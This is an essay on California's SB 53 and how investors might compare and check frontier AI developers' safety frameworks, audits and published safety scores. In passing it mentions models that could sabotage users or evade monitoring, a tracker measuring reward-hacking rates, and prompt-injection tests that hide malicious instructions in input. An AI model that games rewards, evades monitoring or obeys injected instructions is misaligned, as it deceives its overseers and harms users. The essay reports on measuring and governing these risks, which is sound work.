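Anthropic (2025) added an argument about competition when it endorsed the bill that September. A developer that publishes a frank account of its tests gives material to critics and rivals, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. As models become more powerful, the results may be more alarming and the temptation to publish less may grow. Anthropic argued that the law would remove this temptation by creating "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". When it released its own framework in December, Anthropic said the law ensured that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned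 quietly". That would matter to shareholders, who could ask management about any promise it withdrew.

The documents also carry legal weight. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Even so, an investor who reads that a developer tests whether each new model could help with biological weapons can assume that the company's lawyers have reviewed that claim.

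Bommasani and colleagues expected public disclosure to start a "race to the top" among AI companies. If everyone can see what each developer does about safety, a company that does less than its rivals will attract scrutiny, so companies will compete to do better. They said this effect depends on safety measures being "publicly disclosed and verified", a condition that enthusiasts for disclosure tend to leave out.

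Bommasani and colleagues also concluded from the history of tobacco litigation that public and independently verified safety information would protect careful AI developers from lawsuits and leave those with suspect practices most exposed. Cigarette companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain. Litigation eventually made the companies' documents public. In a 1998 settlement, the companies agreed to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. If Bommasani and colleagues are right, a developer's openness today could help investors predict the legal costs its shareholders will bear in ten years' time.

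That last step is an inference. Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm. They did not list investors. Wiener spoke of trust and accountability in general, and Anthropic wrote that "the public deserves visibility" into how companies develop powerful AI.

The argument probably extends to investors most strongly through the share price. Hardly anyone who buys ten shares of Anthropic will read a system card of a few hundred pages, but a few specialists might. If they find something bad and sell, the price falls, and the small shareholder pays a fairer price without reading the card. This works only where there is a market for the shares, so an individual who invests in OpenAI through a bank cannot rely on better-informed people to have already corrected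 the price.

Anthropic had its own interest in supporting SB 53. It already published frameworks and system cards, so the law imposed few new obligations on it while binding competitors that might have preferred to publish less. Even while endorsing the bill, Anthropic said that developers "should be required to provide greater detail" about their tests and safeguards. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill could go further. He had objected to SB 1047 because he thought precise test requirements would quickly go out of date. SB 53's flexibility avoids that problem, but it also lets two companies answer the same question in ways that are hard to compare.

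Anthropic wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. A false statement in either document could presumably violate the ban on misleading statements, but the legal duty to follow a framework applies to the one Anthropic published for compliance. Investors therefore need to know which document contains a promise to tell whether Anthropic has a legal duty to follow it.

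Supporters can fairly answer that the law is new. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness and expected that outside audit requirements might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### The government view

Carnegie's researchers have explained SB 53 mainly in terms of what governments need to know. A few weeks after Newsom signed it, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented it in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) gave the full reasoning a year later in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because regulating AI now may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting to learn more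 may let serious harm come first. They say SB 53 eases the dilemma by "generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies", and that it also lets government bodies verify what the companies say.

On this account, the value of a framework or an incident report depends on whether officials learn from it when they write the next law. It could succeed completely without helping anyone choose between Anthropic and Alphabet. The people making this case are close to the institutions involved. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, and another, Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

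The California report had already described uses for the information that are specific to governments. Officials need it when they buy AI systems for public services, decide whether existing safety practices are good enough or the law should require more, and choose which companies to investigate with their limited staff. Investors have some interest in these decisions but don't make them.

The bill's history supports this view. An earlier version would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to Cal OES, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The change is good evidence of who receives the information but weaker evidence of the law's purpose, because the committee lists it among amendments made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Legislators may have wanted the public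 to have the assessments but lacked the votes.

European rules favor officials over the public. The AI Act directs its disclosures about risk mitigation to the EU, national governments and businesses that build on the models, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives full reports and the public receives summaries at most.

A defender of this arrangement can argue that secrecy improves the information. Bommasani and colleagues note that people often fail to report adverse events even when the law requires it, and that some reporting systems offer confidentiality to encourage them. Their example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. If California published each critical safety incident under the developer's name, a report could reduce a listed company's value by billions within minutes. Its lawyers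 would then have a strong reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly, and its engineers would have a reason not to look too hard for incidents. Investors would get reports promptly, but the reports would be fewer and more sanitised. Nobody has shown that this would happen with AI companies, but anyone who wants the reports published has to address the possibility.

Investors may still gain from what officials know, because an informed regulator can act. It can press a developer to repair a weakness before an accident happens, which protects shareholders who never learn of it. It can also take action that shareholders can see, such as a lawsuit or a recall. Investors may even learn something when the regulator does not act, since they can reason that a regulator with access to the private reports would have stepped in if those reports were bad.

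A regulator's inaction should reassure investors more if the regulator acts readily. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of developers have a serious hidden problem. Within a year, an active regulator takes public action against half of them and, mistakenly, against 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a year without action multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.50 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.51, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. A timid regulator acts against only 5% of the developers with a problem and 0.2% of the others. A year without action then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.95, which lowers the probability only to 9.6%. Action by either regulator raises the probability of a problem to about 74%. Investors should therefore take notice when either regulator acts, but only the active regulator's inaction should reassure them.

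By that standard, the indirect benefit looks more plausible in the EU than in California. The European Commission can order a recall. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and it doesn't require a developer to reduce a serious risk that its own assessment has found. Cal OES officials who read an alarming summary might be able to do little except pass it on. When a regulator does act publicly, the share price drops at once and those holding the shares at the time take the loss. Their only benefit from the regulation is that the next accident is less likely.

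### The audit view

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that SB 53 was a good first step but a poor model for a federal law. It objected that nobody systematically verifies whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also objected that the law sets no minimum for the commitments themselves. As ARI read it, a large company could publish a framework saying, in effect, "we do essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop a commitment by posting a new version. The Assembly committee described the bill as prescribing no particular standards and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which supports ARI's reading.

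ARI's other complaints were that officials could not update the rules quickly or respond to an emergency. New York has since partly addressed the first by giving DIGIT the power to write rules. On standards, ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. New York then moved away from that approach by rewriting the Act to resemble California's law. ARI was writing about protecting the public, but investors have the same difficulty with a promise that may be weak and that nobody checks.

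*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the audit view. It proposes that independent experts with secure access to a developer's private information verify its safety claims and judge its practices against agreed standards. Miles Brundage wrote it at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, with co-authors from more than two dozen institutions, not all of whom endorse every claim. The paper lists investors among the people who need reliable ways to confirm that promised safeguards exist, and argues that frontier AI is unusually hard to invest in responsibly because "uncertainty, liability, and information asymmetries compound."

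Supporters of independent audits think that publishing more would not give investors usable safety information. Some details have to stay secret because they would help attackers or competitors, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion. Investors already rely on auditors this way for company accounts, where they see the auditor's opinion but not the invoices.

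Brundage and colleagues warn that without audits, careful companies may lose out in the market to careless ones. A careful developer spends heavily on safety, while a careless one makes similar claims for much less. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose two developers would each be worth $100 billion if safety cost nothing and accidents never happened. One spends $10 billion on safety, avoids accidents and is worth $90 billion. The other spends nothing, can expect to lose $30 billion to accidents, and is worth $70 billion. Investors who can't tell which is which will pay about $80 billion for either, undervaluing the careful company by $10 billion and overvaluing the careless one by the same amount. An audit that identified the careful company would correct both prices, so that company should be willing to pay up to $10 billion for it.

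Audits range from a quick review of paperwork to months of work inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, is their recommended baseline for frontier developers. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, involves more private information and covers the whole organisation as well as its models. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Even if companies met the paper's near-term recommendations, investors would still have to allow for the possibility that management had deceived the auditor.

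Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Outsiders would get a standard summary of what the auditor examined, the level of assurance and the conclusions. Investors could use these summaries to compare companies, provided auditors apply the assurance levels consistently. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change, because an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

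They want auditors to examine more than the state laws cover, including errors that harm users, data theft and emotional dependence on chatbots. This suits investors because these harms can also be expensive for a developer. They also want every frontier developer to take part, because one company's accident can damage a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. Shareholders in even the most careful developer therefore have reason to want its less careful competitors audited.

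The obvious weakness is that the company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues discuss Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would be badly exposed to this risk because there are so few large frontier developers. The paper therefore proposes a body to inspect AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Such a body would take years to build, and financial auditors still miss frauds despite the Board's inspections.

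Insurers and rating firms, like auditors, could turn safety claims into standard measures. Insurers could charge less to cover businesses that build on audited models, and the premium would give investors a rough price for the risk. Rating firms could score companies against each other. Securities law could make executives answer to shareholders for safety claims as they do for financial ones. Brundage and colleagues make the argument about insurance, but the role for securities law is an inference from their comparison with financial auditing.

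California has begun to adopt parts of this programme. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set rules for AI auditors and for state-approved independent verification organisations, although audits remain voluntary for developers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, was speaking about the safety of Californians when she argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, Newsom released recommendations that would go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training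 through to deployment, and gain the power to shut a model down in an emergency. Adopting these recommendations would meet most of ARI's objections and let officials act on what they read.

### Five questions that divide the views

The three views differ on five factual questions. People who hold these views have rarely made predictions about investors, so the table shows what someone with each view should expect.

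| Question | Disclosure view | Government view | Audit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can investors compare the documents between companies? | Yes, roughly. Companies answer the same questions, and competition should make their answers more alike. | Not well. Officials can make better comparisons from the private filings. | Not until a common standard fixes what companies measure and how. |
| Can investors check the claims? | Well enough. Whistleblowers, researchers and the ban on misleading statements should expose serious falsehoods. | Officials can. Investors have to rely on them. | Only when auditors with private access publish their conclusions. |
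| Do incident reports arrive in time? | Not from the state. Companies, journalists or researchers will have to make serious incidents public. | Officials hear within days, and investors hear when officials act. | Not reliably. Investors need continuous monitoring and audit conclusions that lapse after an incident. |
| Do the safety documents add to securities filings? | Yes. They should describe tests and safeguards for each model that filings leave out. | Only by accident. Informing investors is the job of securities law. | Not much. Both rest on the company's word until someone audits the safety claims as well as the accounts. |
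| Do investors act on safety data? | Yes. Bad results or a dropped commitment should affect prices and funding. | They react to lawsuits, recalls and new laws more than to documents. | They react to audit results and ratings, and much less to companies' own accounts. |

A discouraging answer to the fifth question would weaken the disclosure and audit views most. If investors ignore safety data even when it is comparable, checked and prompt, neither better documents nor audits will change what they pay for a company. Brundage and colleagues seem to expect a reaction, since they worry that a company might sue an auditor whose findings lowered its share price. But they also doubt that market pressure is enough on its own while some developers sell little to outside customers and profits may be years away. The government view could survive discouraging answers to every question in the table,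 because it does not depend on investors reading safety information.

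## Whether the published documents can be compared between companies

SB 53 makes every large developer address the same ten subjects, so supporters of disclosure expect investors to be able to compare developers at least roughly. Investors can compare much of what the companies promise to do about a dangerous model, and who decides what to do. They can't tell from the documents whose models are safer, because each company defines danger in its own words, designs most of its own tests and judges the results itself.

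### Choosing which documents to compare

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has both a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance. It published the compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, and said that its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The documents in each pair cover different risks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, models that might sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation. An investor who compared the Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's legal framework might wrongly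 conclude that Anthropic had no plan for cyberattacks, because that plan is in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of the framework the company wrote for the EU Code, so it covers harmful manipulation, which California doesn't require companies to address. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and has set no risk levels for it, so there is little to compare with other companies' frameworks.

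### How the companies define danger

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as more dangerous. The thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare, since Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
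|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background |
| Lower threshold: help with what | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and using it, with potential for catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Lower threshold: compared with what | Not specified | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
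| Higher threshold: who gets help | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself |
| Higher threshold: help with what | A new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a regulated or new biological threat |
| Higher threshold: compared with what | The best AI models of 2023 | Not specified |

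These definitions could classify the same model differently, even though they look alike. A model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated pathogen with no human help would reach OpenAI's highest tier. Under Anthropic's policy it might cross only the lower threshold, because the weapon isn't new. If both companies had such a model, an investor might hear that OpenAI's had reached the top level and Anthropic's had not, when the difference came from the definitions rather than the models.

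Neither company attaches a test score to these descriptions. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but it doesn't list them in the framework. It makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to being numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's nearest equivalent, its top tier for loss of control, depends on whether a model outperforms the best human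 experts on most complex projects and could evade monitoring. The two companies are measuring different things, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

Google DeepMind also uses its own terms. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to its framework, which it had last revised in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

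The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has outside experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) often criticizes the companies' thresholds as vague. It advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It gives Meta some credit for describing in more detail how it identifies risks and how they might lead to harm. It says xAI's tests have "gaping holes" and notes that there is no data on whether xAI's models can do AI research.

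### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI makes the simplest promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before release, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it won't release a model whose risk after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels.

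The promise depends on the words "sufficiently" and "acceptable", which OpenAI interprets for itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection to the safeguards against misuse, finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The Preparedness Framework may also change soon. Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

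Anthropic's promises are more conditional but also more specific. The company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help make known biological weapons, it promises to keep its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft. It promises to delay a model that can automate AI research in only two situations:

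- Anthropic has a clear lead, in which case it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead;
- every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic and a rival are both about to finish such a model. Anthropic has no lead and the rival has no strong safety measures, so neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but an investor can't treat that as a commitment. This is useful to know because Anthropic's release dates could depend partly on how its competitors behave.

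Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development. The Future of Life Institute says xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Investors can therefore rank xAI below OpenAI and Anthropic on this point. Ranking those two against each other is harder, because one company's promise covers more but is worded more loosely.

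### Who decides, and what outside testing the companies promise

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks.

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to end its leaders' ability to override the group. The institute finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. So investors can't count on anyone other than top management having the final say on most releases at any of the three companies.

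OpenAI promises very little outside testing, saying in its legal framework only that it "may" ask external experts, including independent evaluators, for input. Anthropic promises a full external review of its risk reports only when a model can automate AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. About once a year, Anthropic will hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures.

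The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a diverse range of external testers, even though these promises suggest that Anthropic does more outside testing. OpenAI's "may" could reflect its lawyers' caution rather than its practice, so investors who rank companies by their promises could rank a company lower for careful drafting.

### One risk compared: cyberattacks

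Cyberattack is a useful risk to compare because it has already affected sales. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

OpenAI's clearest statements concern a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities, citing several days of internal tests and the views of experts. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards. The description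 of Astra's abilities closely resembles the top cyber tier in OpenAI's legal framework, although the framework calls that tier "Tier 3" rather than "Critical".

Anthropic's Mythos model had shown similar abilities earlier in the year. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

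An investor can conclude that both models are highly capable at hacking. To allow a ranking, both companies would have to give their models the same targets, tools and time, and define success in the same way. A count of flaws can't be compared directly with a judgement that a model meets a threshold.

The risk left after safeguards is what matters to the public and to shareholders, so even a perfect ranking of models by ability would not rank them by safety. A more capable model can be less risky to release if its safeguards are stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A could complete 60% of a set of attacks and its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. An attacker would succeed 0.6% of the time. Model B could complete only 20% of the attacks, but its safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, so an attacker would succeed 2% of the time.

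Companies may also treat doubtful evidence differently. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two companies with the same inconclusive results might therefore announce opposite conclusions, and the more cautious one would look worse.

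### What outside scores add

The Future of Life Institute tries to solve this problem by having the same people judge every company in its index. The institute says the index is meant to make safety practices ["visible and comparable"]() and so put pressure on companies to improve.

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the published scores are averages.

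| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

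The scores give investors a ranking they could not easily produce themselves. Wide gaps between companies probably reflect real differences, but small gaps may not. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven reviewers agreed that OpenAI was slightly behind Anthropic or were sharply divided.

The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. Other indicators include a company's military work and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. An investor worried about lawsuits or delayed releases might weight these differently. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely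 a model performs in use.

Disclosures required by the new laws probably supply only a minority of the evidence. By a rough count, nine of the 37 indicators concern things that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Four of these cover frameworks, and five cover testing for dangerous capabilities and outside involvement in that testing. Signing the EU Code is not associated with a high score. Mistral signed the whole Code but came last and was advised to publish a full safety framework, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth.

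The California report takes its figures on openness from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores companies on how much they disclose, so a company could score well by publishing alarming results in full. The 2024 edition also predates SB 53.

Any such index becomes outdated. At the start of December, the summer edition was still the one on the Future of Life Institute's website, six months after its evidence ended. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, as Zvi noted in *AI #195* in November.

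### Giving every model the same test

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs 17 tests on models from different developers for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did it 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An investor could not make this comparison using any of the frameworks described above.

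The ranking changed when Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to process. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A single company score would not show Alphabet's shareholders that one of its models ranked near the bottom on one test and another ranked first on a different one.

The words "within 15 attempts" matter a great deal. Suppose every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

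P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts implies that p is about 0.16%. The same model would score about 0.16% if a tester allowed one attempt and about 14% if the tester allowed 100. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figures would differ. But a developer that published only "0.16%" and a rival that published only "14%" could have equally secure models.

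Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It is also developing new tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own model did worst on hidden instructions, so the commercial tie did not obviously improve the company's result. The larger limitation is that most of the behaviour iAfrica lists is much less severe than the catastrophes in the state laws, though Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

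### Comparing a company with its past self: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Investors can avoid the problem of differing definitions by following one company over time, provided the company keeps its own definitions the same. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The old version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version replaced this commitment with separate company plans and industry recommendations, and with conditional promises to delay.

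Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also gave up listing in advance the exact controls future models would need, an approach it had found too rigid.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals and the company will publicly grade its progress on them, though it says they are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify the risks. It must also cover models used inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier reports described. The rewrite gave investors a weaker promise but more information, including some about internal use that SB 53 requires companies to report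 only to state officials.

Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy is easy to notice but fairly hard to study. The company keeps a public log with links to old versions of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). For the minor updates of April and May 2026, the log also links to marked-up copies that show every change, but it lists none for the February rewrite. The policy's own changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences and refers readers to a separate explanation.

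A patient reader can still learn a good deal from the log, which contains disclosures that few companies volunteer. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a research threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy containing that threshold. A shareholder could reasonably have asked about the timing, although it doesn't prove that one caused the other, and a rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

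Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their promises to pause, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place commitments a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

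By GovAI's argument, comparing documents can mislead investors, because a company that leaves an unrealistic promise on its website looks safer than one that withdraws it. Investors should probably give Anthropic some credit for its candour, but they should also lower their estimate of what it will do if a careless rival catches up.

### Whether a common template would help

Requiring every company to fill in the same form would make the documents easier to compare. The main objection is that nobody yet knows what the form should measure, so an early one could lock in poor measures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how much detail frameworks should contain as a choice California still has to make.

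Anthropic's changelog supports this objection. The first version of its policy required staff to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities and to leave a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. The company dropped both rules in 2024 because it found that specific methods could go out of date and that the science could not support a precise margin. It has revised its definition of automated research twice since February 2026. If legislators had copied the 2023 policy into law, companies might still be reporting numbers that Anthropic itself has abandoned.

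OpenAI has proposed a common measure of capability based on perplexity combined with other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

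Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies partly because their models split text into pieces differently. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the pieces. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 1 in 2^3000. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 pieces, its perplexity is 2^(3000/1000), or 8. If the second splits it into 1,500, its perplexity is 2^(3000/1500), or 4. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look far better, although both predicted the passage equally well. A law that set limits by raw perplexity would therefore reward companies for changing how they split text.

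These are good arguments against requiring a particular measure or passing score, but much weaker ones against specifying what a company must say about its tests. A developer could keep inventing better tests while stating, under the same headings each time, who ran the test, how many attempts they had, whether the safeguards were on, what they compared the model with and what result would have counted as a failure. Investors could then allow for differences between companies and still understand old entries after the tests changed.

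METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, provided a starting point in August 2025 when it released a template framework that anyone can use for free. The template is based mainly on the EU Code and has example wording and blank sections. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also argued for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". OpenAI has a practical reason to want them because, InfoCom reports, it paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. If OpenAI can't make that comparison, a shareholder relying on the published documents has little chance of doing so. New York's DIGIT office could use its rule-making power to require the common headings, and could revise them as the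 tests improve.

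## Whether the published claims can be checked

Most of what developers publish about safety concerns internal work, such as the tests their staff ran and the filters they built. An investor who can't inspect that work has reason to believe a claim about it only if the company could face a heavy penalty for a false claim or someone independent has checked it.

These reasons depend on each other. A company that cared only about money would make a false claim whenever:

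gain from the claim > probability of exposure × cost of exposure

Penalties increase what a company loses if a false claim is exposed, while auditors and whistleblowers make exposure more likely. The expected loss from lying is the product of the two, so if either is close to zero, lying carries little risk, however large the fine or thorough the audit.

### What developers may not say

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers more than the documents the Act requires, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). If a chief executive falsely told a television interviewer that outside experts had tested a model for biological risks, the company could be as liable as if it had published the claim in a system card.

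The ban is narrow in other ways. It wouldn't cover a false claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm, because self-harm isn't a catastrophic risk under the Act's definition. The Act forbids every frontier developer to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model and had $400 million in revenue could break the rule without owing a penalty under the Act.

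Legislators added the good-faith exception while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. To qualify, a statement must have been reasonable as well as made in good faith. If an executive sincerely believed a model was safe after glancing at one badly designed test, calling it safe would probably not be reasonable.

In practice, the exception probably protects judgements more than facts. If a company wrongly states that "two outside teams tested this model for three weeks", it will struggle to explain the error, because that is a matter of fact. A company can usually find a reasonable basis for a statement like "We judge that this model cannot evade our monitoring", which is an opinion about uncertain evidence. Investors can therefore rely more on factual statements, although judgements are usually more informative about the danger.

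### What a false statement could cost

SB 53 sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and those months contained 273 days, or 393,120 minutes:

$33.2 billion ÷ 393,120 minutes ≈ $84,500 a minute

$1 million ÷ $84,500 a minute ≈ 12 minutes

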